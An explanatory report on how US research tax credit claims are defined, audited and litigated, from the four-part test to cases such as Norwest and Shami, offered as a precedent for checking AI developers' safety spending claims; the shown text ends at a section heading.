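# Research tax credit audits as a precedent for verifying AI safety spending

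## What a research tax credit pays for and how a claim is checked

A research tax credit lowers a company's tax bill in return for spending on research and development. The United States has had one since 1981, and Britain, Canada, Australia and several other countries run similar schemes. The credit covers only research, so a company claiming it has to identify which salaries, materials and contractors' bills were for research. The company knows far more about the work than the tax office does, and it gains money by counting more of its spending as research. Someone outside the company, usually a tax official and occasionally a judge, has to decide whether the claim is correct.

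Outsiders face the same problem when an AI developer reports spending a certain sum, or share of its resources, on safety work (a *safety spending claim*). No official examines these claims the way tax officials examine research tax credit claims.

Section 41 of the Internal Revenue Code, the federal tax statute, establishes the US *research credit* under the title *Credit for increasing research activities*. Treasury Department regulations provide the details, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) examines claims. Congress and the Treasury revised the definition of research several times before 2016. The version in force in 2026 starts with a list of costs.

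### Which costs can count

The research tax credit is calculated from only four kinds of cost, together called a company's *qualified research expenses*. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 6765* (2025), which accompany the form for claiming the credit, list them as wages, supplies, rented computers and payments for contract research.

A company can count the wages of people who do the research, their immediate supervisors, and people who directly support the work, such as a laboratory worker who cleans the equipment or a clerk who compiles the data. A manager one level further up does not count as a supervisor, even if they are a research scientist, and payroll staff who prepare the scientists' salaries do not count as support. *Research Credits on the Farm*, an Iowa State University explainer by Tidgren, defines supplies as all tangible property except land, improvements to land, and property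 that a business writes off over several years. A company can therefore count a laboratory's chemicals but not its building. Computer rental counts only if the machines are off the company's premises and the company is neither their operator nor their primary user. The company can usually count 65 percent of what it pays for contract research, or 75 percent for a qualifying research consortium and 100 percent for some energy research.

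These limits exclude some of what people ordinarily call research spending. The credit does not cover depreciation on laboratory equipment or the cost of obtaining a patent, although other parts of the tax code can treat both as research costs. A company's published research and development figure can therefore differ considerably from its qualified research expenses for the same year, even when both are correct.

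### The four-part test

A cost on the list counts only if the work behind it is *qualified research*, which means it meets all four conditions of the *four-part test*. The company must meet these conditions separately for each *business component*, which is any product, process, software, technique, formula or invention that the company intends to sell, lease, license or use in its own business. A product and its manufacturing process are separate components, so a company that wants credit for both must show that each qualifies on its own.

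A Treasury regulation, section 1.41-4, sets out the detailed rules for every tax year that ended on 31 December 2003 or later. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, carries it under the title *Qualified research for expenditures paid or incurred in taxable years*. The best official source on what an examiner looks for under each condition is the IRS's *Audit techniques guide* (2005), a manual for IRS staff that tax advisers still cited in 2026.

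The cost must first be a research expenditure under section 174A, which Congress added in 2025 to let companies deduct domestic research spending. (The regulation still refers to the older section 174.) The money must pay for research in the experimental or laboratory sense, meaning work that aims to remove an uncertainty about developing or improving a product. An examiner therefore asks what the company did not know when it began. There was an uncertainty if the information available to the company did not establish whether it could develop or improve the product, how to do so, or what the design should be. A company can therefore meet this test by working out something that a rival already knows but keeps secret. Routine quality checks, management studies, consumer surveys and advertising do not meet it.

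The information the company seeks must also be technological in nature. The examiner checks that the experiments relied on the physical or biological sciences, engineering or computer science. This requirement is fairly easy to meet, since the company need not go beyond the common knowledge of skilled people in its field and the project need not succeed. A US patent, other than a design patent, is conclusive evidence that the requirement is met, but the IRS reminds its examiners that a patent holder still has to meet the other conditions.

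The company must also intend to use the information to develop a new or improved business component. Examiners start by asking for a list of projects that fully describes each one and names the component it relates to. According to the IRS, companies often lump all their research into one broad category. Examiners can do little with such a claim, because the conditions apply to individual components, not to departments or the company as a whole.

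The last condition, which decides much of what qualifies, is the *process of experimentation*. The company must identify an uncertainty and one or more alternatives that might remove it, then evaluate those alternatives, for example by modelling, simulation or systematic trial and error. The work must aim to improve function, performance, reliability or quality; changes of style, taste or colour do not count. At least 80 percent of the company's research activities for the component must belong to this process (the *substantially all rule*).

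Two examples in the eCFR show how similar qualified research and ordinary development can look. In the first, a company needs software to spread incoming requests across its web servers. It decides, without testing any alternative, to use a separate server and a "round robin" method, which hands each request to the next machine in turn. This is not qualified research. In the second, a company needs software for the same job but finds that existing algorithms cannot cope with its volatile traffic, so it does qualified research by designing and testing several new ones. Both companies employ programmers and end up with working software, so an examiner could not tell the cases apart from the finished programs or the payroll alone and would also need evidence of how each company did the work.

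If a component fails the test as a whole, the *shrink-back rule* lets the company apply the same conditions to its most significant part, then to smaller parts, until one passes or the most basic element fails. In another of the regulation's examples, a manufacturer installs a commercial system for managing orders, stock and shipping. The project as a whole fails the test because most of the effort goes into choosing among the vendor's templates. But the manufacturer also tests several newly designed caching algorithms to keep data consistent between its old and new systems. That work qualifies by itself, so the manufacturer can include only the costs of that work in its claim.

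### Work that never counts

Congress also excluded eight kinds of activity, whatever their technical merit.

The credit does not cover work done after commercial production begins. Production counts as having begun as soon as the component is ready for sale or use, or meets the company's basic functional and economic requirements. Trial production runs and debugging count as work after that point. An examiner may look for a "product release" document, in which the responsible managers sign off that the design is finished. The credit also excludes adapting an existing product to one customer's needs, and copying an existing product from a physical examination, blueprints or public information. Surveys and studies are excluded too, including market research, management techniques, routine data collection and ordinary quality-control testing.

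The credit also excludes research in the social sciences, arts or humanities, research done outside the United States and its territories, and research funded by someone else. A contractor can claim the credit only if its payment depends on the research succeeding and it keeps substantial rights in the results.

The remaining exclusion covers software for a company's own administration, such as payroll, accounting or facilities management. Such software must pass an additional test to earn the credit. It must promise a substantial and measurable improvement, its development must carry significant economic risk because of technical uncertainty, and the company must not have been able to buy something that would do the job.

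The IRS tells its examiners that "taxpayer labels are not controlling" for these exclusions and that they should look at the activity itself rather than its name or purpose. In its guide's example, developing a new formula for artists' paint can be qualified research even though it serves the arts, but research into Van Gogh's life cannot.

### The calculation

The credit rewards an increase in research, so the formula compares this year's qualified research expenses with a measure of the past. Under the simpler of the two methods, the alternative simplified credit, the company takes the average of its expenses in the three preceding years, halves it, and receives 14 percent of whatever this year's expenses exceed that by:

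credit = 14% × (this year's expenses − 50% × prior three-year average)

Suppose a company has qualifying expenses of $100 million this year and averaged $80 million over the three years before. Half the average is $40 million, and the credit is 14 percent of the $60 million above that, or $8.4 million. If the company had no qualifying expenses in at least one of the three prior years, the credit is instead 6 percent of this year's expenses, or $6 million.

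Both figures leave out the credit's effect on the research deduction. A company that takes the full credit must subtract it from the research spending it deducts from its income. It can instead elect a smaller credit and keep the whole deduction. Under the IRS instructions, the smaller credit is 79 percent of the full one, so the $8.4 million would become about $6.6 million.

Under the older "regular" method, the credit is 20 percent of research expenses above a *base amount*. The base amount is the company's average gross receipts over the previous four years multiplied by a fixed-base percentage. For long-established companies, that percentage is the ratio of research expenses to receipts between 1984 and 1988, up to a ceiling of 16 percent. Newer companies start at 3 percent and later use a ratio from their own history. A company with a fixed-base percentage of 3 percent and average receipts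 of $2 billion has a base amount of $60 million, so if it has $100 million in research expenses, its credit is 20% × ($100 million − $60 million) = $8 million. The base amount must be at least half of the current year's research expenses, so the credit can't exceed 10 percent of those expenses.

Under the simplified method, an extra $1 million of qualified expenses adds $140,000 to this year's credit. It also raises the average used to calculate later credits, which reduces the credit by about $23,000 in each of the next three years. The company gains the same amount whether the million paid for new research or for ordinary work that it has begun to call research. *Relabelling* means reporting existing or ordinary spending under a favoured name without changing the work.

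If a company counts a new category of cost this year, it must also count that category in the earlier years used in the calculation. Suppose that $15 million of the $100 million in the earlier example is product testing, and that the company spent the same amount on testing every year but never counted it before. Under its old definition, it would have claimed 14% × (85 − 40) = $6.3 million. Adding the testing to the current year alone raises the credit to $8.4 million. Correcting the earlier years as well raises their average from $80 million to $95 million and reduces the credit to $7.35 million. In its *Research Credit Claims Audit Techniques Guide* (2008), a manual on refund claims, the IRS tells examiners that a company must prove that its research spending increased, not just that the spending occurred.

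### How an examination runs

A company claims the credit on its annual return or later, on an amended return that asks for a refund. Refund claims often result from a study by an outside consultant, who searches past years for work that might qualify. These claims must include specified information about the research. If a claim filed up to 10 January 2026 lacked that information, the IRS gave the company 45 days to add it.

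The agency then decides which claims to examine. Examination teams that want to pursue a research issue at a large company refer it to a specialist Research Risk Review Team, according to IRS instructions reproduced by Tax Notes, a tax news service. The IRS also uses software to pick out unusual returns. In *Research Credit Audits*, Roberson, Donatello and colleagues (2026) expect this software to flag credits that jump without a matching change in revenue or headcount, and first claims from mature businesses whose products have not changed. All four authors work for the accounting firm KPMG and describe the process from the taxpayer's side, so this is an informed guess about IRS practice.

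The IRS begins its examinations of large businesses with a planning phase (IRS, 2025). For the research credit, the IRS's *Audit techniques guide* (2005) recommends that examiners meet with the company early and ask who prepared the calculation, whether they worked from accounts, interviews, surveys or estimates, and whether anyone wrote the supporting documents while the research was going on. If the company sent questionnaires to its employees, the examiner should ask for the forms, the answers and any instructions.

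The examiner then requests documents, and the IRS advises staff to keep these requests "bite-sized". Early requests cover the chart of accounts, organisation charts, job titles, wages by employee and contracts. Later ones cover documents that the company produced for its own reasons, such as project authorisations, budgets, progress reports, laboratory data and minutes of board meetings. These are useful because the people who wrote them were not usually thinking about the tax credit. If a consultant prepared the claim, the examiner also asks for the consultant's working files and any analysis of how risky the company's position was.

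The IRS is wary of the studies. They tend to fill several binders, and examiners have generally found that the binders don't prove the expenses. The guide also warns that an examiner may end up auditing the consultant's method instead of the research. It cautions that adjustments based only on criticism of the method often stand little chance in an appeal or in court. The examiner has to decide independently what evidence the claim needs.

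A company must link each expense to a qualifying activity. Companies that keep accounts by project can generally do this, but those that keep accounts by department often cannot, and commonly ask a manager instead what percentage of each employee's time went on research, sometimes years afterwards. The IRS tells examiners not to accept such percentages without supporting evidence.

The examiner checks the paper record by interviewing people with first-hand knowledge of the projects, usually technical staff or supervisors. The examiner should bring a colleague to take notes and ask any questions the examiner misses. The visit may include a tour of the research facilities.

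Someone has to judge whether an uncertainty was real and whether the tests addressed it, and tax examiners are rarely scientists. The IRS assigns research expenditures to its Engineering Program, which employs general, industrial, mining and petroleum engineers along with appraisers and financial analysts. For software, the audit guide suggests using computer audit specialists, and funds for outside experts have occasionally been available for some industries. This expertise has become scarcer. Roberson and colleagues cite a ProPublica report of March 2025 that the IRS had cut 120 of the roughly 260 engineering jobs in its large-business division. They add that junior engineers with little experience of the relevant industry now handle examinations more often, and that the IRS has cancelled its contracts with MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that used to review cases about internal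 software. They have seen no meaningful drop in the number of examinations.

At the end of the examination, the examiner accepts the claim or proposes an adjustment, which may remove some of the expenses or the whole credit. If a refund claim has too little support to be worth examining, the IRS can issue a notice of disallowance without an examination. A company that disagrees can go to Appeals, a separate office within the IRS that lost about 28 percent of its staff in 2025. To avoid a full appeal, the two sides can use "fast-track settlement" to try to resolve a specific deadlock while the examination is still open. Mediation is available if Appeals fails to produce an agreement. Before filing its return, a company with a large recurring claim can also apply for an agreement that covers the current year and up to four more.

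Disputes still unresolved after these steps go to court, often to the US Tax Court, where a company can contest an IRS decision before paying the disputed tax. The two sides can be far apart, as in *George v. Commissioner*, which the Tax Court decided in February 2026. As Tidgren recounts, a consulting firm had reviewed a large poultry producer's past operations and identified seven research trials between 2012 and 2014, with $63.0 million of expenses, mostly for chicken feed, and $4.5 million of credit. The IRS found no qualified research. The judge considered each trial separately and allowed $14.3 million of expenses, about 23 percent of the expenses claimed. One trial qualified because the company had compared a new breed with its existing one, using experimental and control flocks. A supposed test of higher drug doses failed because the feed records did not show any change in dose. The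 company also could not prove its expenses for the earlier years in the formula, so the court applied the 6 percent rate, which yields a credit of about $0.9 million on $14.3 million of expenses.

### Burden of proof, records and penalties

The company bears the burden of proving that its work met all four conditions and that the expenses were what it claimed. Tidgren explains that courts treat a tax credit as a favour from the legislature and expect a claimant to establish its right to the credit clearly, so the company loses if the evidence is missing or ambiguous. This rule matters a great deal in a field where the company holds nearly all the information, because an outsider could seldom prove that spending was mislabelled.

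Paragraph (d) of regulation 1.41-4 requires the company to keep records "in sufficiently usable form and detail" to substantiate that its expenses are eligible. It does not require any particular document, such as a timesheet or project log. *Substantiation*, the proof that the work took place, qualified and cost what the company claimed, can rely on testimony as well as documents. Examiners nonetheless begin with *contemporaneous records*, documents that staff made during the work. Under the records chapter of the IRS's *Audit Techniques Guide* (2005), failure to keep adequate records is a ground for refusing the credit. Courts accept estimates, but only within limits.

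The regulation also lets the IRS and a company agree in advance on which records the company will keep. The IRS set up a programme for such agreements with larger businesses in 2004. A company that keeps the agreed records generally will not lose the credit for lack of substantiation, but the agreement does not settle whether its activities were research.

A company can face penalties in addition to losing the credit. If a wrong claim led it to underpay its tax, the IRS can add an accuracy-related penalty for negligence or a substantial understatement, as it sought to do in *George*. A separate penalty covers erroneous refund claims. Advisers who prepare returns and studies can also be penalized under sections 6694 and 6701 of the tax code. A refund claim must be signed under penalty of perjury, so the signer is personally responsible for any statement they know to be false.

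## 1981 to 2016: deciding what counts as research

Congress created the research credit in 1981 without defining research. The general definition used today dates from January 2004, and the rules on software a company writes for itself date from October 2016. In between, Congress, the Treasury and the courts argued mainly about whether work counts as research if it is new to the company but not to anyone else.

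### A definition borrowed from a deduction

The Economic Recovery Tax Act of 1981 took its meaning of research from section 174 of the tax code, which already let companies deduct research costs as they paid them but did not define research. In *Norwest Corp. v. Comm'r* (1998), a Tax Court opinion about a bank's software, Judge Jacobs explained that the section 174 regulations referred to costs "in the experimental or laboratory sense". The Treasury did not add the regulations' passage on discovering information to remove uncertainty until 1994.

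A vague definition of research matters less for a deduction than for a credit. A company can usually deduct its engineers' salaries as an ordinary business cost, so it gains little by calling their work research. Under the credit, calling the work research reduced the company's tax further.

At hearings in 1984, Treasury officials and members of a House subcommittee complained that fast food restaurants, fashion designers and hair stylists were claiming the credit. This account comes from comments that the Treasury summarized when it proposed new tax regulations in December 2001. In 1986, the Senate Finance Committee wrote that some companies had claimed the credit for "virtually any expenses relating to product development". The Treasury had told Congress that many claimants did no high-technology work.

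Congress responded in the Tax Reform Act of 1986 by writing a definition into section 41. It kept the link to section 174 as the first condition and added the other three parts of the four-part test. The conference report, in which the House and Senate explain the final version of a bill, gave examples. New kinds of annuity, legal forms and advertising were not technological, while chemists testing a new drug and engineers designing integrated circuits were doing qualified research.

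The Act also added most of today's exclusions and broadened the existing one for the social sciences. It excluded software for a company's own use as well, except for any that the Treasury might allow by regulation.

Congress has since changed the deduction behind the first condition. A 2017 law made companies spread their research deductions over several years, starting in 2022. Section 174A restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in 2025. The credit now depends on that section, but the tests from 1986 remain in place.

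### New to the field or new to the company

The 1986 Act required research to be "undertaken for the purpose of discovering information" but did not specify to whom the information had to be new. Companies had no regulations to settle the point. The Treasury had proposed rules for the original credit in January 1983 (Tax Notes) but did not complete them until May 1989. By then Congress had replaced the definition, and the completed rules generally left out the 1986 changes (Federal Register, 1998). The Treasury first proposed rules on the new definition in that 1998 notice, twelve years after the Act.

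The Treasury issued a final version, Treasury Decision 8930 (T.D. 8930), on 3 January 2001. It required a company to seek knowledge that "exceeds, expands, or refines the common knowledge of skilled professionals" in its field. The rule's text, *Qualified research for expenditures paid or incurred on or after January 3, 2001*, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2002), defined common knowledge as what those professionals should have known after a reasonable investigation. This excluded a rival's trade secrets, and a small advance was enough to meet the test.

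The Treasury defended this "discovery test" in the preamble to the January 2001 Internal Revenue Code regulations. Congress had created the credit to make the US economy more innovative, and several courts had already required discovery in this sense. A footnote in the 1986 conference report also mentioned research "intended to expand or refine existing principles of computer science". The economic argument for the test is that other firms can learn from knowledge that is new to everyone, whereas a company that rediscovers a known method mostly helps itself. One commenter supported the test for this reason in Tax Notes' *Writer Sends Copy of Article on Final Research Credit Regs*.

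Companies objected that the statute did not contain the test. They read "discovering information" as just connecting the word "research" to the kind of information required, and argued that a company that resolved its own uncertainty had discovered enough. They also complained that they would have to "prove a negative" by showing that nobody skilled in the field already had the answer. Others doubted that examiners with limited scientific expertise could judge what a whole field knew, and expected them to treat similar companies differently.

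The Treasury had tried to address some of these objections in the January rule. If a company wrote down early in a project what it wanted to learn and why it believed this went beyond common knowledge, the IRS would presume the company was right unless the agency could show that the answer was already common knowledge. The IRS also met Canadian officials to discuss how they worked with industry on their own credit.

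The Treasury and the IRS suspended the rule on 31 January 2001, four weeks after issuing it, and the IRS's *Comments on Research Credit Regulations* (2001) asked for new comments. In December, the Treasury proposed dropping the discovery test. Its press release, reprinted in Tax Notes, called the test the "single greatest source of controversy" in its disputes with taxpayers.

In the December proposal, the Treasury reversed its reading of the legislative history. It treated the footnote on computer science as one clear example of technological research instead of a general rule. It argued that Congress had complained in 1986 about claims for work that was not technological at all, and had meant "discovering information" to separate such work from science and engineering. Both readings are plausible, because the congressional committees complained in their reports that claims were too broad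 but did not say how new the resulting knowledge had to be.

The final regulations, Treasury Decision 9104 (T.D. 9104), appeared in the Federal Register (2004) on 2 January 2004. They introduced the present test of uncertainty, which depends on what the company knows rather than on the common knowledge of its field.

### The same project under both rules

In an example from the 2001 rule, a manufacturer wants to make an improved product from a material it has never used, and it does not know how. Skilled people in the field would have known if they had looked into it. The work is therefore not qualified research, even though the manufacturer is uncertain and may be able to deduct the costs as research under section 174.

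Under the 2004 rule, the manufacturer passes this part of the test if the information available to it does not establish the method. It will probably still not get the credit if it simply asks a supplier. In the 2004 regulations, a company that needs to spray a different paint fails because the maker of the spraying machines tells it which nozzle to buy, and the company only checks that the nozzle works as specified. The manufacturer can qualify if it tests several ways of handling the material. A food producer in the same regulations qualifies this way. Its shredding blades break when it makes them thinner, so it tries different designs and materials until it finds one that works.

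The 2004 rule is easier to apply because nobody has to establish what an entire field knows, but it gives outsiders less to check. An independent engineer can say what was common knowledge in 1995, whereas evidence of what one company knew is mostly in its files and its employees' memories. The rule also doesn't specify how hard a company must look for an existing answer before it can claim uncertainty. An auditor of safety spending would face a similar choice between asking whether work is new to the field or new to the developer.

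The Treasury relied on the process of experimentation requirement to keep ordinary development from qualifying for the credit. The 1998 proposal required a company to form a hypothesis, design an experiment, record the results and then refine or discard the hypothesis. Companies replied that industrial research often does not work this way, and the January 2001 rule made the steps optional. That rule still required a company to compare more than one alternative, and it excluded work on a product's design if the company already knew that it could make the product and how to make it. The December proposal dropped both restrictions.

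One commenter pointed out that the right design is always uncertain at the start, so companies might now count all their design costs as research. In response, the 2004 regulations state that uncertainty about a product does not make all the work on it experimentation. It is also not enough for a company to show that it solved the problem if it did not evaluate possible solutions along the way.

The regulations are looser about work that accompanies an experiment. In one example, a car maker lowers a vehicle's bonnet to save fuel and has to redesign the airflow and cooling underneath. Repeated modelling and testing make up 85 percent of the project's activities, and the other 15 percent involve no evaluation of alternatives. The project passes because the experimental share is above 80 percent. The remaining work can also count, as long as it meets the section 174 condition and no exclusion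 applies. A company can therefore correctly report some work as qualified research even though it would fail the test on its own.

### Software for a company's own use

Software caused a separate dispute that lasted longer. The 1986 conference report set out the three extra tests for internal-use software, on innovation, economic risk and commercial availability, for the Treasury to put into regulations. Its examples of innovation were a substantial cut in cost or gain in speed. The Treasury did not propose regulations until January 1997, and according to the Journal of Accountancy these did "little more than echo" the conference report.

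The Tax Court therefore had to interpret these tests in *Norwest*. Norwest, a Minneapolis bank holding company, was already contesting several tax bills in court when it hired the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand to look for research credits in its software work. The accountants concluded that 67 of 118 projects qualified. The bank and the IRS agreed to try eight of the 67 as a sample and apply the outcome to the rest by a formula. They also agreed that the bank had proved $20.6 million of the $22.7 million it claimed to have spent on the eight, so the main question left for the judge was whether the work was research.

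The judge had to interpret the four general conditions and the three extra tests together. He consulted a dictionary and the committee reports for the meaning of "discover". He decided that information had to be new to the field, because the credit was meant to help the economy and not just the company claiming it. The uncertainty also had to be technical, so doubt about whether a project would stay within budget or improve the business did not count. Norwest proposed numerical thresholds, such as a 5 to 20 percent improvement for "substantial", but the judge rejected them. He concluded that Congress had reserved the credit for internal software that "ventured into uncharted territory".

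Each side brought a computer scientist. Drew McDermott of Yale, for the bank, thought that all eight projects qualified, though he came to doubt the payroll system. Randall Davis of MIT, for the IRS, thought that none did and that the bank had done routine software development. But when asked to rank the projects by how much they resembled research, both experts put the same three at the top and the payroll system at or near the bottom. They disagreed mainly about how much a project had to resemble research to qualify.

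Jacobs allowed the credit for one of the eight projects, the Strategic Banking System. Norwest had joined another bank and a software company to build it, aiming to link all of a customer's accounts, which banks had kept in separate systems. The project passed all seven tests, including that it seek knowledge beyond what the field already had and involve substantial technical risk. The other seven projects, among them the payroll and general ledger systems, each failed at least one test. The Strategic Banking System made up about 60 percent of the sample's proven costs, so counting it as one project in eight understates its share of the money at stake.

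The Treasury then changed its mind several times about which software was internal. The January 2001 rule included software that a bank or consultancy used to serve its customers, but waived the three extra tests for some features that no competitor offered. The December proposal removed that waiver and presumed that all software was internal unless the company meant to sell, lease, license or otherwise market it for a separate charge. Commenters objected to treating service companies less favourably than manufacturers, whose production software could avoid the extra tests. The Treasury left the subject out of the 2004 regulations.

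Under the final regulations of October 2016, software is internal only if the company develops it for general and administrative functions, meaning financial management, human resources and support services (Federal Register, 2016). A bank's payroll program is still internal, but a program that lets customers start transactions themselves generally is not. Software that does both kinds of work is presumed to be internal, except for any part the company can identify as serving only outsiders.

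Internal software must still pass the three extra tests, now called the "high threshold of innovation" test. According to The Tax Adviser, a magazine for tax practitioners, the final regulations make clear that the test does not require a "revolutionary discovery". It is easier to meet than the uncharted territory standard in *Norwest*, but much harder than the general test.

The 2016 regulations also based the purpose of software on what the company intended when development began. Some companies wanted the IRS to consider how they eventually used a program, because plans often change during development and early intentions are hard to prove. The Treasury disagreed, reasoning that the credit is supposed to encourage research and that a later change of plan cannot have encouraged spending that had already happened. If a company later improves an internal program to sell it, only the improvements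 are exempt from the stricter rules for internal software.

### Who paid for the delay

After the 1986 Act, it took 17 years to produce usable final regulations for the general definition of research, and 30 years for internal-use software. Throughout that time, companies had to file returns and the IRS had to examine them. The IRS's *Research Tax Credit* (1999), a paper on internal-use software, told examiners that they could consider the proposed regulations but should not cite them as authority.

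Companies bore much of the burden. Norwest did the disputed work between 1986 and 1991 and learned in 1998 which of it qualified. It had to pay for an accounting study and an expert witness, and the experts on both sides read thousands of pages and interviewed many of its employees. A smaller firm, Tax and Accounting Software Corporation, won its credit in district court but lost it on appeal, as the Journal of Accountancy reported. Companies that gave up on a claim because they could not predict the result left no court record, so the cases show only part of the burden.

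The public paid as well, because the loose definition in place before 1986 let companies claim credits for work that Congress had not meant to support. The government also had to pay for the examinations and its own experts. When the Treasury relaxed the definition in 2004, the IRS promised not to challenge claims for earlier years that fit the new rules. This spared companies further argument, but the government could end up paying for research that companies had finished before the easier definition existed.

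## 2001 to 2014: when an estimate is enough proof

A company knows what it paid each engineer last year, but it often has no record of how many hours the engineer spent on qualified research. Wages can make up nearly all of a claim, so those hours can determine most of the credit. In four disputes between 2001 and 2014, federal courts had to decide whether a company could estimate the hours afterwards.

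Under Treasury regulation 1.41-2, a company multiplies an employee's wages by the share of working time that the employee spent on qualified research, or on directly supervising or supporting it. The company can use another method if it shows that the method is more appropriate. Once the share reaches 80 percent, the company can count all of the employee's wages. For someone who earns $1 million, an estimate of 80 percent instead of 79 percent adds $210,000 to the wages counted. This threshold is separate from the substantially all rule, which applies to the work on a business component.

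All four companies were S corporations, whose owners report the company's profits and credits on their own tax returns, so the cases are named after people.

### The Cohan rule

The rule on estimates comes from a dispute over the expenses of George M. Cohan, a Broadway performer and producer. He had spent heavily on travel and entertaining but could not itemize the costs. The Board of Tax Appeals, which later became the Tax Court, accepted that he had spent a good deal and that the expenses were allowable, but it refused him any deduction because it could not tell how much he had spent.

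Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed in *Cohan v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1930). He held that the Board should make "as close an approximation as it can", and that its estimate could be strongly unfavorable to Cohan because the lack of records was his own fault. Hand reasoned that allowing nothing was inconsistent with the Board's finding that Cohan had spent something.

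The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court whose territory includes Texas, set a limit on this rule in *Williams v. United States* (1957). There must be enough evidence to satisfy the court that the taxpayer spent at least the amount the court allows. Without that evidence, the allowance would be "unguided largesse", a phrase that Judge Owen repeated in *Shami v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2014).

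Nobody doubted that Cohan's train fares and dinners were the kind of expense he could deduct. A research claim is harder to judge, because without records a court may not know whether the employee did any qualified research, let alone how much.

### The argument over time records

Claimants point out that the regulations do not prescribe any particular kind of record. They argue that engineers write specifications, code and test reports because they need them to build the product, but have no such reason to keep time sheets, let alone ones that divide the day according to section 41. They add that a company that certainly did research should not lose the whole credit just because nobody recorded the hours.

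They also complain that the IRS enforced a stricter rule than the Treasury had written. According to The Tax Adviser, examinations became harder after the agency made refund claims for the credit a "Tier I" issue, its highest examination priority. Examiners then routinely rejected claims that did not meet exacting documentation standards.

The government's case rests on who makes the estimates, and when. The M&Tax Report's *Tax Credits and the Cohan Rule*, an article by a law firm, described a "cottage industry" of accountants and lawyers who helped companies claim the credit, usually on amended returns and generally for a contingent fee, which meant they earned more if the claim was larger. These advisers know the four-part test before they ask anyone what they did, and can easily describe ordinary work in its terms. In its opinion in *George*, the U.S. Tax Court (2026) asked "which came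 first, the research or the research credit study?" The employees they interview are recalling events from years earlier, and many still work for the company that wants the refund.

A company can do real research without recording the hours spent on it, but only the company could have recorded them. If it first thinks of claiming the credit years later, the credit cannot have persuaded it to do the research.

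### Claims made years after the work

Applied Systems sold software that independent insurance agencies used to manage clients and calculate premiums. It claimed no research credit on its original returns for 1990 to 1992. In December 1993 it hired a new tax manager, who interviewed employees and identified the people and activities he believed qualified. The company then filed amended returns claiming credits of $235,536, $127,426 and $289,449 for the three years, based on the wages of 227 employees. The owners added 21 employees and $635,371 of wages to the claim in 1997, when the case was already in court.

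In *Nicholas E. Eustace, et al. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2001), Judge Foley of the Tax Court allowed none of the claimed credit. He called the reconstruction "unreliable, inaccurate, incomplete, and wholly insufficient" to establish what the employees had done. The owners' own witnesses also weakened the claim. The company had written about 3,000 programs to calculate premiums, and its computer expert testified that he found it hard to think of writing each one as research. A vice president said that the staff on another project had been working out what the product should do and had not yet written any code.

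As a fallback, the owners relied on the shrink-back rule, under which some smaller part of the software might qualify even if the whole did not. They admitted that they could not connect salaries to work on the smaller parts, but argued that *Cohan* required the court to divide up the salaries for them, which Foley declined to do.

The owners lost again in the Seventh Circuit. In *Nicholas E. Eustace, et al. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2002), Judge Easterbrook held that the company had done only normal software development. He wrote that if every step to resolve uncertainty were experimentation, then looking for a parking space would be too. Because the ruling was not based on the owners' records, it leaves open what a court should do with weak time estimates when the work itself meets the definition of research. Both courts used the strict definition that the Treasury dropped in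 2004.

That question came up in the case of Arthur McFerrin, a chemical engineer who owned KMCO, a maker of commodity and specialty chemicals, and several related companies. None of the companies claimed the credit on their 1999 returns. In May 2003 KMCO hired alliantgroup, a tax consultancy, to study whether it was eligible. McFerrin filed an amended return that September claiming $472,092, and less than a month later the IRS, through a clerical error, sent him $601,228, including interest. The government sued in 2005 to get the money back.

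The trial judge found no records of the hours employees had worked on any project, or of the hours and supplies that went into research. He refused to rely on rough estimates that employees made years later, and ordered McFerrin to repay the refund. In *United States of America v. McFerrin* (2009), Judge Clement of the Fifth Circuit set that judgment aside because the trial judge had used the old, strict definition of research, although the government now conceded that McFerrin could rely on the new one. The new definition could change the result, since the trial judge had accepted that a few of the projects might have involved "some research".

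The government replied that the missing records defeated the claim under any definition. Clement rejected this. If McFerrin could show that some activities were qualified research, she wrote, the court "should estimate" what they cost. It did not have to accept figures the company had reconstructed years later, but it should consider testimony and what employees knew about the business. She sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether there had been any qualified research and, if so, to estimate its cost.

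McFerrin also had an unusual advantage. Because the government was suing to recover a refund it had already paid, it had to prove how much of the refund was wrong. A company that contests a denied credit normally has to prove its own case.

### Two executives and the laboratory

Claimants in a case about hair products tried to use *McFerrin* to require an estimate. Farouk Systems, which made the BioSilk and CHI brands, had several hundred employees, 18 to 27 of them in research and development. Using studies by alliantgroup, it claimed about $16.8 million of qualified research expenses for 2003, $11.5 million for 2004 and $4.0 million for 2005. These produced credits of about $1.07 million, $749,000 and $261,000.

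Two men accounted for more than 80 percent of the wages in each year's claim. Farouk Shami, the founder and chairman, earned between $8.0 million and $9.5 million a year. John McCall, whose committee handled sales and marketing, earned $5.7 million in 2003 and $1.8 million in 2004. Neither had formal training in science or engineering. The owners claimed that both men spent 80 percent of their time on research and development in 2003 and 2004, the threshold at which all of a person's wages count. For 2005 they claimed 35 percent of Shami's time.

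At trial, the government accepted that experimentation was taking place and stopped contesting the wages of ordinary staff. It contested only the pay of the highest earners, so the company had to prove what Shami and McCall themselves had done.

Almost none of the company's many records concerned McCall or Shami. The owners wanted to introduce more than 4,500 pages of laboratory records, and the court accepted several hundred as samples. None of those pages mentioned McCall. A few dozen showed that Shami had "approved" a document, without explaining what approval involved. The owners also produced memoranda and emails giving Shami test results, but no replies from him.

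That left the owners with the testimony of Shami, McCall, one of the company's chemists and its creative director. Former employees contradicted Shami, and nobody else supported McCall's account. In *Shami v. Commr* (2012), Judge Kroupa of the Tax Court said the owners needed to substantiate the two men's time. She found all four witnesses "self-serving and unreliable" and allowed none of the two men's wages. She also refused to make an estimate, because she read *McFerrin* as keeping the older requirement that a court have a reasonable basis for its figure.

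The Fifth Circuit, which had decided *McFerrin*, agreed with her in January 2014. Owen explained that *Cohan* does not apply until the claimant proves a right to some benefit, which here meant proving the employee did some qualified work. Even then, a court can refuse to estimate if it has no reasonable basis for a number. The owners argued that Shami must at least have supervised research, since he ran a company that did it. But the regulations count only immediate supervisors, and most of the evidence suggested he supervised the laboratory's managers. A patent that named him as co-inventor did not help either, because nobody had explained how much of his pay was for that invention.

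The owners did win a smaller point when Owen restored about $435,000 of supply costs for which they had offered no evidence. The government's lawyer had told the trial court that only the two men's pay remained in dispute, and Owen held the government to that statement. The courts examined only what the two sides contested, so an expense could survive a trial without anyone checking it.

### A spreadsheet that held up

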